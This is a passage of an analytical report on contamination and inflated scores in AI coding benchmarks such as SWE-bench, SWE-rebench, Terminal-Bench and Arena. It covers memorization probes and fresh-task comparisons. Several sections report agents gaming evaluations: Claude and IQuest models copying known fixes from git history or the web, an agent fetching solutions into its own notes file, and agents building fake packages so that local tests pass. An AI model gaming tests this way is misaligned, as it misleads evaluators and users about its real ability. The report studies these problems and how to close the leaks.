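Training of this kind should make a model better at fixing bugs, because it gets practice at finding the right file in a large project, reproducing an error and checking that a change breaks nothing else. But it also gets practice at things that matter only in the test. For example, the Pylint task described earlier rejects any solution whose helper function isn't called `get_annotation`. A model that has read thousands of merged pull requests will be better at guessing what maintainers call their functions, so it will pass more tests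 like that one. It may also learn to expect a single well-described issue with a short fix, and then do worse on vague requests.

The IQuest team removed overlaps with common benchmarks from its data, using n-gram matching, which looks for shared runs of words, and MinHash, which quickly estimates how similar two documents are. These filters catch copies and near-copies, but they would not catch a different bug in the same part of Django, the web framework that supplies 231 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They could also miss a benchmark fix inside a much larger patch.

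These practices are not unique to China. OpenAI notes that many model providers train on the repositories that SWE-bench tasks come from. Closed American developers publish less about their training data, so the Chinese reports are better evidence of what the industry does than of a difference between countries.

### Asking a model to finish the question

The simplest way to look for memorised test items is to show a model the start of a question and see whether it can write the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. One problem is to find how many positive integers n > 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B supplied the rest of the question exactly and went on to the correct answer, 7. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B,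 an American model of similar size, made up a different question about divisors.

The table shows how often five models completed a problem word for word when given the first 60% of it. AIME is a yearly American mathematics contest, and LiveMathBench is a set of problems released in May 2025.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
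| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 43.6% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B (chat version) | 7.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The most convincing control is Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own performance on other problems. If the model were just good at guessing how mathematics problems end, it would have completed some of the new ones too, but it completed none. It also completed only 0.4% of MinervaMath, an older public set, so it had not memorised every benchmark on the web.

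Llama is a weaker control, at least for answers. Given only 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% correctly and Llama 2.4%. But Llama solved only 1.6% of the complete questions in the same set-up, so we can learn little from its failure on partial ones.

Other researchers had found that reinforcement learning with random rewards improved Qwen's mathematics scores but not Llama's. To test whether memorization was the cause, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems from random numbers and operations, which no model could have seen. On these problems, only correct rewards improved scores steadily. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards had led Qwen to retrieve memorized answers.

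Much of the apparent gain from training came from the model adapting to the standard chat format, since the starting model scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with that format and 72.2% without it.

The study is strong evidence that Qwen2.5's training data contained MATH-500 problems, but it is not evidence that Alibaba put them there on purpose. Wu and colleagues attribute the contamination to large-scale web crawling, since the problems and their solutions have been copied to GitHub. The 54.6% can't be converted into a number of points to subtract from Qwen's score, because a model may have memorized a problem it could have solved anyway.

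The Qwen3-14B base model completed 43.6% of the problems, while the chat version completed 7.4%. A base model is the result of the first and longest stage of training, before the developer trains it to hold a conversation. The chat version starts from the base model's weights, so it was trained on the same problems, but chat training seems to make memorized text harder to extract. Alibaba publishes its base models, so anyone can run this test on them. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the base models behind GPT and Claude, and a low completion rate from their finished chat models would not show that the test problems were absent from their training data.

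### Naming the file without seeing the code

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) applied a similar idea to coding tasks. Liang and colleagues gave models only the text of an issue and asked which file contained the bug. An agent would normally search the repository for that file. The best model named the right file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but the best result on projects outside the benchmark was 53%. Liang and colleagues also asked models to reproduce code from memory. According to a summary of that work in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), frontier models reproduced SWE-bench reference patches far more often than matched code from elsewhere.

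*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* raises several objections to the file-path result. Liang and colleagues gave no margin of error for the gap. The two groups of tasks come from different projects and may differ in how long the issues are or how complex the fixes are. Human reviewers had also picked the Verified tasks for being clearly described, which should make the file easier to guess.

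Familiarity with a project can be enough to identify the right file from a bug report, without any memory of SWE-bench. A developer who had worked on Django for years could often do it. A model can reach 53% on other projects with general knowledge and the clues in the issue. The remaining 23 points may come partly from memory of the benchmark, but Django and SymPy are also famous projects that will appear many times in a model's training data.

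### Interrogating a model about a task

A model may have memorized a task but not show it when asked a fixed question, so OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, reference patch and tests. It had 15 turns with each model and could change its approach after each turn, for instance by writing the opening words of the model's reply. A judge model rated how much new information about the task the questioned model revealed. When recall looked strong, a second judge checked whether GPT-5 had given the answer away. People then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

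All three models could recall the reference patch or exact details of the description for some tasks, though the published examples are not equally convincing:

- GPT-5.2 learned from a hint that a Django function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It wrote a patch that also checks for a missing password, as the original fix does, although the hint had not mentioned passwords.
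- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from Astropy, an astronomy library, along with the lines of code below it. But the original fix deleted those lines, so they were in the project's public code before the fix, and the model could have learned them from any old copy of Astropy.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task ID and a request for the text. It gave the substance of the issue and the exact change to the code, with the correct line numbers. This points more directly to the benchmark, since the ID is the benchmark's own label, although the number in it is also that of the original pull request.

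OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 nearly impossible tasks. The tests for one of them require a new setting called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled `edit_only` from around version 4.1 of Django, and it added the setting because hidden tests might check for it. It could have learned this from Django's release notes without ever seeing SWE-bench, but even this relatively innocent contamination helped it pass a task that should have been nearly impossible.

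These probes can't be used to rank developers, because OpenAI published examples of recall but no count of how many tasks each model remembered, and it tested no Chinese model. It ran the same kind of check on SWE-Bench Pro and found fewer and milder cases. No model could reproduce a complete reference patch.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar exercise with human experts, who revealed each issue piece by piece and watched for the model to mention details they had not yet given. Every model tested showed clear signs of leaked data on more than 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. That figure includes cases where a model only named the right file or function, which general knowledge of the project might explain. In more than 18% of tasks, the model recalled parts of the patch or the tests, which general knowledge less easily explains.

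### Disguising the code

Recall alone does not show that a model's score depends on memory. To measure that dependence, Chen and colleagues kept the tasks of SWE-bench Verified but made the repositories look unfamiliar. They reworded the issue, renamed files, classes and functions, shuffled the order of definitions, and rewrote the code around the bug without changing what it did. For example, a Django class called `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They left the bug in place and used the same tests to check whether the model had fixed it.

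| Model | Original code | Disguised code | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

The Chinese model, from DeepSeek, lost the least. Gemini's fall is not quite comparable with the others, because Chen and colleagues ran it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leaked data. DeepSeek's model also made up for the lost names by searching more. Its average number of actions per task rose from 46 to 100, while GPT-5.4-mini's rose from 11 to 20.

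Most of the loss came from the new names. Renaming alone lowered the scores of DeepSeek's model and the two GPT models by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered the DeepSeek model's score by 2 points and the GPT models' scores not at all. If the models had mainly memorised the benchmark's questions, rewording them should have lowered scores more. The results fit better with the models having learned Django and a few other famous projects well. That knowledge is real, but it won't help a company whose code has never been public.

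Strange names could also make any task harder, whether or not a model has seen the original. Chen and colleagues checked this with 110 tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This is only weak evidence that the disguise itself does not make tasks harder, because the sample is small. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its passes when the tasks were disguised. A similar drop here would be only four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide. The study did not run this control on DeepSeek's model.

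### New tasks of the same kind

Evaluators can write new tasks that a model can't have memorized. In 2024 a team at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of more than 1,200 school arithmetic problems that match an older benchmark, GSM8k, in style and difficulty. A model that had learned arithmetic should do about equally well on both. The leading closed models did, while several families of open-weight models scored lower on the new problems. A Yi model from the Chinese company 01.AI fell the most, by 8 points, but Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models also did consistently worse. Models that could more readily reproduce GSM8k's text tended to fall further, though the link was loose.

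Some benchmarks keep adding new problems as the old ones age. SWE-rebench, from the cloud company Nebius, collects recent GitHub issues and runs every model in a standard set-up. According to Nebius' *SWE-rebench* announcement, it does this because models have probably seen the tasks in any fixed benchmark and because differences between harnesses make scores hard to compare. The leaderboard flags a result if any of the tasks are older than the model.

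SWE-rebench (2026) lists results on 57 tasks from February 2026, with five attempts at each. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 65.3%, and GPT-5.2 scored 64.4%. Z.ai's GLM-5 tied with GPT-5.4 on 62.8%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro on 62.3%. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 60.9% and the largest Qwen3.5 model 59.9%. The first twelve entries are within 6 points of one another, while the 95% margin for a score near 63% on 57 tasks is about 12 points either way. The leaderboard prints much smaller error figures, such as 0.66 points for Claude Opus 4.6, which can only reflect variation between repeated runs of the same tasks. So the best Chinese open-weight models were close to the best American ones on new tasks, and the ranking within the leading group means very little.

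The next table compares these results with the SWE-bench Verified scores that the programmer Simon Willison reported in February 2026. It covers seven of the models that appear in both rankings.

| Model | Country | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, February 2026 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | US | 72.8% | 64.4% | 8.4 |
| GLM-5 | China | 72.8% | 62.8% | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US | 75.6% | 65.3% | 10.3 |
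| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | US | 72.8% | 60.0% | 12.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | 71.4% | 58.5% | 12.9 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | China | 75.8% | 54.6% | 21.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | US | 75.8% | 52.5% | 23.3 |

Scores fell by an average of 14.7 points for the table's three Chinese models and 13.7 for its four American ones. MiniMax M2.5 dropped from a tie for second on the old test to 23rd on the new one. Google's Gemini 3 Flash also tied for second on the old test and fell further, so MiniMax's drop looks less suspicious than it might on its own.

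None of these falls measures the share of the score that came from memory. The two leaderboards use different settings; GPT-5.2, for example, ran at high effort on one and medium on the other. The new tasks also vary widely in difficulty. Kimi K2.5 scored 37.9% on SWE-rebench in January, 6 points below the older Kimi K2 Thinking, and 58.5% in February, 1 point above it. The model was the same in both months, but the tasks were different, and SWE-rebench had dropped its limit of 80 steps and begun to give models the names of functions that some tests call.

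New tasks can also be faulty. SWE-rebench's July 2026 release has 111 tasks in five programming languages, and *VERSE* (2026), a study of agent software that used them, excluded four Java tasks because their reference solutions failed in its set-up. Someone also has to keep producing new tasks. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live still add them, but the last public set from LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, ends in September 2025.

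### The same exam a year later

AIME's organisers write new questions every year, so a model that finished training in 2024 could have seen that year's questions but not those of 2025. One analyst used Artificial Analysis's scores for both years to calculate how much each model's score fell. Seven Chinese models lost an average of 21% of their 2024 score (13.7 points), and twelve Western models lost 10% (4.5 points). The p-value was 0.09, meaning a gap this large would appear about one time in eleven if there were no real difference between the groups.

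Data from two other testers showed a smaller gap between Chinese and Western models. Scores from GAIR, a Chinese research group, fell by 19.4% for the Chinese models and 15.6% for the Western ones. In Vals AI's scores, the falls were nearly equal, at 11.2% and 10.8%. The analyst set these results aside because both testers had included many weak models, whose scores are noisy. When the analyst kept only the top models in the Artificial Analysis data, the gap was still 9 percentage points.

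The objection about weak models is fair, but the Artificial Analysis figures have the same problem. GPT-4o fell from 15% to 6%, a 60% loss that accounts for almost half of the average Western fall. Without it, the Western fall would be about 6% and the gap would be wider. Kimi K2 seems to be listed twice among the Chinese models, with 2025 scores of 57.0% and 49.5%, a difference of more than two questions on a 30-question exam. With so few models and questions, the result depends heavily on which models are in the sample.

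Memorization may still explain part of the gap. Among models that scored above 80% on the 2024 exam, the three Chinese ones fell by 13 points on average and the five Western ones by 3.4, so weakness doesn't explain the whole gap. But while MiniMax-M1 fell by 23.7 points and DeepSeek-R1 by 13.3, the largest Qwen3 model fell by only 2, which is odd if memorization is the explanation. Wu and colleagues found that a base model in the Qwen3 family could complete a third of the AIME 2024 questions word for word, so a model can evidently remember an exam and still do well on the next one.

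### From a fall to an accusation

A lower score on new tasks has several innocent explanations, one of which is that the new tasks may be harder. This seems unlikely for AIME, since human contestants did slightly better in 2025 than in 2024, although a different mix of topics could still be harder for models than for people. On SWE-rebench, the January and February results show that difficulty alone can change a score by as much as the drops in question.

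Weaker models' scores also tend to fall further. *BenchChecker* (2026) recalculated scores on SWE-bench Verified after removing tasks with signs of contamination. The gap between reported and recalculated scores shrank from 42.5% for models released in 2023 to 5.2% for those released in 2025, and models with higher reported scores lost less. If Chinese models are somewhat behind American ones, their scores should fall a little more on new material even if their developers have been just as careful. A fair comparison would match models by ability as well as release date.

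Contamination is also easier to look for in open-weight models. Researchers can download Qwen's base models and test them thoroughly, but they can only query GPT or Claude through an API. One would therefore expect more published evidence against open-weight models even if closed models were equally contaminated. When OpenAI closely examined three closed models, it found recall of benchmark material in all of them.

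None of these studies isolates a difference between Chinese and American developers. The AIME comparison comes closest to testing for one, but the difference it found nearly disappears with another tester's data. The study of disguised repositories suggests the opposite, but it included only one Chinese model and no current American flagship. On SWE-rebench, the two groups' scores fell by about the same amount. There is good evidence that models from both countries have seen benchmark answers, but these studies provide no evidence that any of the developers deliberately trained on test items.

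Training toward a test is harder to rule out, because fresh tasks don't catch it. SWE-rebench takes its tasks from GitHub issues and grades solutions with the projects' own tests, as SWE-bench does and as DeepSeek did for its training tasks. A model that has specialised in this kind of problem will do well on all of them, however new they are. Private tests such as PortBench, which the US government used to re-test Chinese models, can check whether the skill extends to other kinds of problem.

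## Leaderboard entries found to be inflated

There is rarely a trace of when or how a model learned an answer in training. Answers that reach the model during the test are easier to find, because most harnesses record every command the agent ran and its output. People who read these records have found inflated results from Chinese and American developers, and from companies that build harnesses around other developers' models.

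The Terminal-Bench team distinguishes reward hacking from cheating. In reward hacking, a model exploits a loophole to pass a task without showing the skill the task should measure, most often by finding the solution online. In cheating, the people who submit an entry change the benchmark in their agent's favour or give the agent information about specific tasks. A company also inflates scores when it tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best result, but neither term covers this practice.

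### IQuest-Coder-V1

In early January 2026, IQuestLab announced a 40-billion-parameter coding model and reported that it scored 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. The laboratory belongs to Ubiquant, a Beijing hedge fund, according to Clauday's *IQuest-Coder-V1*. The laboratory's own comparison table lists the best closed model, Claude Opus 4.5, at 80.9%. One reader on Hacker News asked how a model of that size could beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1.

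According to AiCybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, IQuestLab had used outdated containers in which the model could find the human fix in the project's history. Most software projects track their code with Git, which keeps every past version, and a SWE-bench environment must leave out every version from the fix onwards. By one count, the model copied from the history in 24.4% of its runs. IQuestLab reran the test in the official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2%, which ties with Gemini 3 Pro and is just below GPT-5.1.

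The correction lowered the number of passes from 407 to 381 out of 500 tasks, a drop of 26. The model used the look-up in 24.4% of the runs, or 122, so it must have either been able to solve most of those tasks without the look-up or failed them even with it. Some of the drop could also be due to chance, since scores on this benchmark vary by a few points from one run to the next.

The evidence points to carelessness more than intent. IQuestLab's *IQuest-Coder-V1 Model Family Update* provides the complete run records and evaluation code for download, and a laboratory trying to hide the look-ups would be unlikely to publish proof of them. The leak also began with a bug in the benchmark itself. In another Hacker News thread, members of the SWE-bench team called it "a classic bug" and said that their code to hide the later history had not worked. They had patched it, but old copies of the containers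 still had the problem.

One critic on the forum accepted that the error was an oversight but said the researchers could not have looked at a single output, because they would have noticed it immediately. That is a fair criticism of how the laboratory checked its work.

The reason the model searched the history is less clear. A SWE-bench team member said the bug seemed to affect only recent models and suggested they might have learned to do this late in training. The reinforcement learning that IQuestLab and many other developers use gives the same reward whether the model wrote the fix or copied it.

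The corrected score may still overstate the model's ability. In the *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report*, the version that scores 76.2% on SWE-bench Verified scores 33.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Gemini 3 Pro has the same score on Verified but reaches 54.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores three points lower than IQuest-Coder-V1 on Verified but 13 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

### Claude and Composer on SWE-Bench Pro

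SWE-Bench Pro, the harder successor to Verified, had the same leak. In May 2026 the company Datacurve launched a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, and published an audit of runs on SWE-Bench Pro. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* (2026), Datacurve found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 each read the answer from the project history in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed.

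A Datacurve speaker gave higher figures for attempts in a talk. According to the summary in AI Engineer (2026), Opus 4.6 tried to recover a fix from the history in 25% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 18%, compared with about 1% for Google's Gemini models and zero for OpenAI's GPT models. These percentages include failed attempts, and the speaker did not say how many runs they were based on.

The coding-tool company Cursor then measured how much looking up known fixes adds to a score. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) describes an AI auditor that read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 without knowing which had passed. The auditor judged that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful runs. Opus found the fix online in 57% of all runs and in the project history in 9%.

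Sometimes the environment contained a hint that a solution existed. One task came from a bug reported in 2019 in jq, a data-processing program. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed in the container, but that copy already included the fix. The agent concluded that someone had solved the problem and searched for the solution.

Jain ran the benchmark again with the history removed and the internet blocked, except for sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor also tested both models on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark that covers several programming languages.

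| Model and effort setting | Standard set-up | History and internet closed | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Composer placed ninth of the 18 model and effort-setting combinations that Jain lists for the standard set-up, and last with the leaks closed. Look-ups can therefore change a leaderboard's rankings as well as the overall level of its scores.

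Cursor had made the same mistake as IQuestLab. Its copies of the SWE-bench containers dated from before the patch, as Jain acknowledges in a footnote. Cursor has an interest in discrediting public benchmarks because it promotes its own private one, but it also published the worst result for its own product.

### How much a look-up is worth

The share of a model's passes that involved a look-up overstates how much its score was inflated, because a model often copies a fix that it could have written. Opus 4.8 passed about 637 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks, and about 401 of those passes (63%) involved a look-up. Closing the leaks reduced its passes by about 103.

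Scale AI and Reflection AI observed something similar while repairing SWE-Bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that an unnamed frontier model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks.

| Model and benchmark | Tasks with a look-up | Passes lost once testers closed the leak | Lost passes as a share of look-ups |
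|---|---|---|---|
| IQuest-Coder-V1, SWE-bench Verified | 122 | 26 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, SWE-Bench Pro | about 401 | about 103 | 26% |
| Unnamed frontier model, SWE-Bench Pro | 351 | 114 | 32% |

The rows are not exactly comparable. The IQuest figure also counts look-ups in failed runs, and the loss for the first two models is the net change in the whole score. Any second run also fails a few tasks by chance. Still, in all three cases, between a fifth and a third of the look-ups seem to have turned a failure into a pass.

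This may also explain an apparent conflict over Claude Opus 4.6. Datacurve found the model reading answers in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed, but Jain found that closing the leaks lowered the model's SWE-Bench Pro score by less than one point. The model may have mostly looked up fixes it could have found by itself. It may also have searched less often in Cursor's set-up, since Jain notes that attempts depend on the prompt and became more frequent when the model was told to keep working without stopping.

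Anthropic's published score for Opus 4.6 does not seem to have gained from look-ups either. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, blocked access to the history and to GitHub in its own tests. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives Opus 4.6 a score of 56.7%, higher than the 53.4% Anthropic reported.

### Closing the leaks

The repairs are simple in principle. The tester removes the repository's later history before the agent starts, cuts off internet access, and grades the finished patch in a separate environment that the agent has never had access to. Epoch AI already does the first two in its own runs of SWE-bench Verified. CAIS blocked a list of GitHub addresses and warned that stronger models might find ways around its fixes.

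In their tests of version 2, Dan and colleagues let each agent contact only the server running its model. When they left the network open for comparison, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own project in 25.

Some tasks need a software package that the container lacks. With the network cut off, a few agents could not download it and built a fake one instead. Gemini did this on three tasks, and Claude Opus 5 and the open-weight model Inkling did it too. These runs passed when the grader ran inside the agent's container but failed in a fresh one, because the fake files were not part of the submitted patch.

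Two Chinese open-weight models did well under these stricter conditions. Version 2 has 642 tasks, after Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the originals and dropped 89. Moonshot's Kimi K3 solved 97.5% of them and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 solved 95.6%, compared with 99.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 96.9% for GPT-6 Astra. On the 51 hardest tasks, Kimi solved 45, GLM 43, Opus 50 and Astra 46. Looking up fixes during the test cannot explain these scores, but the models could have memorized the fixes, which were public before any of the models existed.

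### DeepSWE's own faults

Datacurve built DeepSWE to keep models from recalling memorised answers or looking them up. According to Epoch AI, it has 113 tasks in 91 open-source projects. Datacurve's staff wrote the tasks from scratch and never contributed the solutions to the projects, so there is no public fix to find. They also wrote tests that check what the program does instead of how the agent wrote it.

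The first version of DeepSWE had a weakness similar to the one Datacurve had criticised in SWE-Bench Pro. An agent could see the project's later history and could have copied from it if the project's programmers had built a similar feature. Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) removed that history and moved grading to a separate container. Datacurve also searched the projects for features like those in its tasks and found none as of 5 June, so this kind of copying probably did not affect the earlier scores.

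The update also fixed unreliable tests and software packages whose versions had changed. Datacurve ran ten combinations of model and effort setting on both versions, and eight of the scores changed by less than four points. GPT-5.5 at medium effort gained 6 points, and Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37%. Datacurve describes the new scores as close to the old ones, which is true of most of them, but Gemini's nine-point gain is large relative to its original score.

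The leaderboard's error margins are also too small for comparing models in general. Claude Fable 5 leads version 1.1 with 70% ± 4, followed by GPT-5.5 with 67% ± 6, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code has 31% ± 1. Like SWE-rebench's error figures, these margins leave out the chance variation from the choice of tasks. With only 113 tasks, that variation is about 8 points either way for each of the three models, so the order of the top two is uncertain. The 36-point gap between Kimi K2.7 Code and GPT-5.5 is much too large to be chance, although K2.7 Code is older than K3.

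### Harness builders on Terminal-Bench

Entries on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard often pair a model from one company with a harness from another. If a harness builder gives the agent an answer, the model also looks better, even if its developer wasn't involved. The Terminal-Bench team named three harness builders in an integrity notice for version 2.0.

OpenBlock, which makes an agent called OB-1, had changed the time limits in an entry for version 1.0. The company told the team it had not realised that this was against the rules, and it resubmitted shortly afterwards. OB-1 also contained encrypted solutions to the tasks. The team removed the agent from the leaderboard, and OpenBlock apologised publicly. This case has the strongest evidence of intent of any described here, because the solutions are unlikely to have been encrypted by accident.

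QuantFlow's agent, Pilot, uploaded the tests for each task during set-up. QuantFlow said this happened by accident when it adapted its internal code for the submission. The leaderboard team took the entry down and invited the company to submit again.

The third case is harder to classify. ForgeCode's agent starts each task by writing a file of instructions for itself, and in several runs it fetched the solution from the internet and put it in that file. The Terminal-Bench team changed those runs' scores to zero, its penalty for reward hacking. Whether the builder or the model is to blame depends on whether anyone at ForgeCode intended the file to hold solutions, which can't be determined from the outcome of the runs.

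Under the new rules, a builder must submit the run record for every pass. An AI judge reads the records, and any run it catches using a loophole scores zero, though the builder can appeal. If the team finds that the builder cheated, it removes the whole entry immediately and then decides whether to allow another.

The team also promised to publish the judge's code so that builders can check their entries before submitting them. A dishonest builder could use it to test whether an entry would pass. The system also depends on builders to supply complete records. Artificial Analysis avoids most of these problems on Terminal-Bench 4.0 by running every model itself in the same plain harness.

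### Private testing on Arena

A company can also raise its score without a leak by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. The best-known example comes from Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one. The site ranks models by turning these votes into chess-style ratings.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a handful of companies could test several unreleased variants on Chatbot Arena and withdraw scores they did not want published. Meta tested 27 private variants before it launched the open-weight Llama 4 in April 2025.

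Meta advertised a second-place Arena rating for Llama 4 Maverick, but the rating belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. Meta released the weights of a different version, which came 32nd when Arena tested it. Arena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made the difference clearer.

Arena rejected the broader charge of unfairness, replying to Singh and colleagues that every developer was welcome to submit more models and that a company was not treated unfairly just because a competitor chose to test more. It also saw no sense in publishing scores for models the public could not use. This reply addresses the complaint about access better than the statistical complaint. Even if every company had the same right to test 27 variants, a company that tested all 27 would expect a higher published score than an equally good competitor that tested only one.

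Arena's policies also put Chinese open-weight models at a disadvantage to closed American ones. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) quotes Singh and colleagues' finding that Arena showed closed models to voters more often and removed fewer of them. Companies whose models appear more often collect more prompts and votes, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that even limited extra data of this kind could improve performance by up to 112%, in relative terms, on a test made from similar prompts.

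### What choosing the best of several adds

Suppose a company has two variants that are equally good. Each measured rating is the true rating plus a random error with standard deviation σ. The higher of two numbers X and Y is their average plus half the distance between them:

max(X, Y) = (X + Y)/2 + |X − Y|/2

When a company tests two equally good variants and publishes the higher rating, that rating equals the average of the two ratings plus half the distance between them. The errors in the average tend to cancel out, but the distance is never negative. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average distance is 2σ/√π. Publishing the higher rating therefore raises the company's score by half of that, σ/√π or about 0.56σ, on average.

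Suppose each variant receives 1,000 votes against opponents of equal strength. The standard error of its win rate is then √(0.5 × 0.5/1000), or 1.6 percentage points. On the usual chess-style scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so near an even match one percentage point of win rate equals about 7 rating points. σ is therefore about 11 rating points.

| Equally good variants tested | Expected gain from publishing the best | In rating points, if σ = 11 |
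|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 13 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00σ | 22 |

With 27 variants, the company's published rating would be 22 points too high on average. A model with a true lead of 22 points wins 53% of votes instead of 50%, so the inflation makes little difference to any one user, but it could move a model past several close competitors. More votes reduce the inflation. With 10,000 votes per variant, σ is 3.5 points and the expected inflation is about 7 points.

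Real variants differ in quality, and choosing the best is an ordinary part of developing a model. If the true ratings of the 27 variants also have a standard deviation of 11 points, the best measured rating will be about 31 points above the average, and about half of that advantage will be real. Users get the real half if the company releases the variant it picked. Meta advertised the rating of one version and released another, so its users did not get even the real half. Arena could remove the half that is luck by rating the released model only on votes cast after the company chose it.

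The same thing can happen on a coding benchmark with one model, if the developer runs the test several times and publishes the best score. Under the rough estimate used earlier for Kimi on Terminal-Bench 4.0, variation within tasks makes up 34% of the simple variance, so a score from one attempt per task has a standard deviation of about 3.4 points between runs. The best of five runs would be about 4 points too high on average. Publishing the average of all runs avoids this inflation.

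### Why the cases do not give a rate

People discovered almost all of these cases because they could read the run records. IQuestLab published its own records, and Cursor examined its own product. Inflation is less likely to be discovered when a company publishes only a score, so these cases cannot show how many leaderboard entries are inflated.

These cases are also a poor basis for comparing countries, because auditors have looked mainly at American models. IQuestLab is the only Chinese developer among them. All 18 combinations in Jain's list come from Anthropic, OpenAI or Cursor. Dan and colleagues reported a count of visits to code-hosting sites for Claude Opus 5, but not for Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3.

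A comparison would also have to account for the models' capability. NIST, the US standards agency, describes an experiment in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made versions of common benchmarks that a model could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and the more capable ones generally did so more often. Jain's results fit this pattern within one family of models, since closing the leaks barely lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score but lowered Opus 4.8's by 14 points. If Chinese models are somewhat less capable than the best American ones, they might look up fewer answers even if their developers take no more care to prevent it.

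## How test settings change the score of the same model

Two testers can publish different scores for the same model even if both report honestly and stop it from looking up answers. A benchmark fixes the tasks and the tests but often leaves the other settings to the tester. For an open-weight model, the tester also chooses whose servers to use. OpenBlock broke Terminal-Bench's rules by changing the time limits for a leaderboard entry, but a developer can choose its own limits for the scores it publishes with a model release.

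### Harness and time limit

Buchanan and colleagues ran OpenAI's models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in two harnesses, OpenAI's Codex and the benchmark's own Terminus 2. Under the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points lower in Terminus 2 than in Codex, and GPT-5.4 mini scored 29.9 points lower.

Allowing up to 32 times as long for each task closed most of the gap for GPT-5.4 and cut it to 5 points for GPT-5.4 mini. So the models could solve most of the same tasks in Terminus 2, but they needed longer.

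More than half of failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended because time ran out. The share was 68% in Claude Code and 18% in Google's Gemini CLI. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 in Terminus 2 was one of the combinations of model and agent that ran out of time most often. Buchanan and colleagues ran Kimi through Together AI, an outside hosting company, so its score may partly reflect the speed of Together's servers.

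The Terminal-Bench team has also run several models in two harnesses. The table shows results from the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard in mid-2026.

| Model | In its developer's harness | In Terminus 2 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 78.2% | +5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 74.6% | +4.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% | 80.4% | +2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% | 70.3% | +0.4 |
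| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% | 74.4% | −8.1 |

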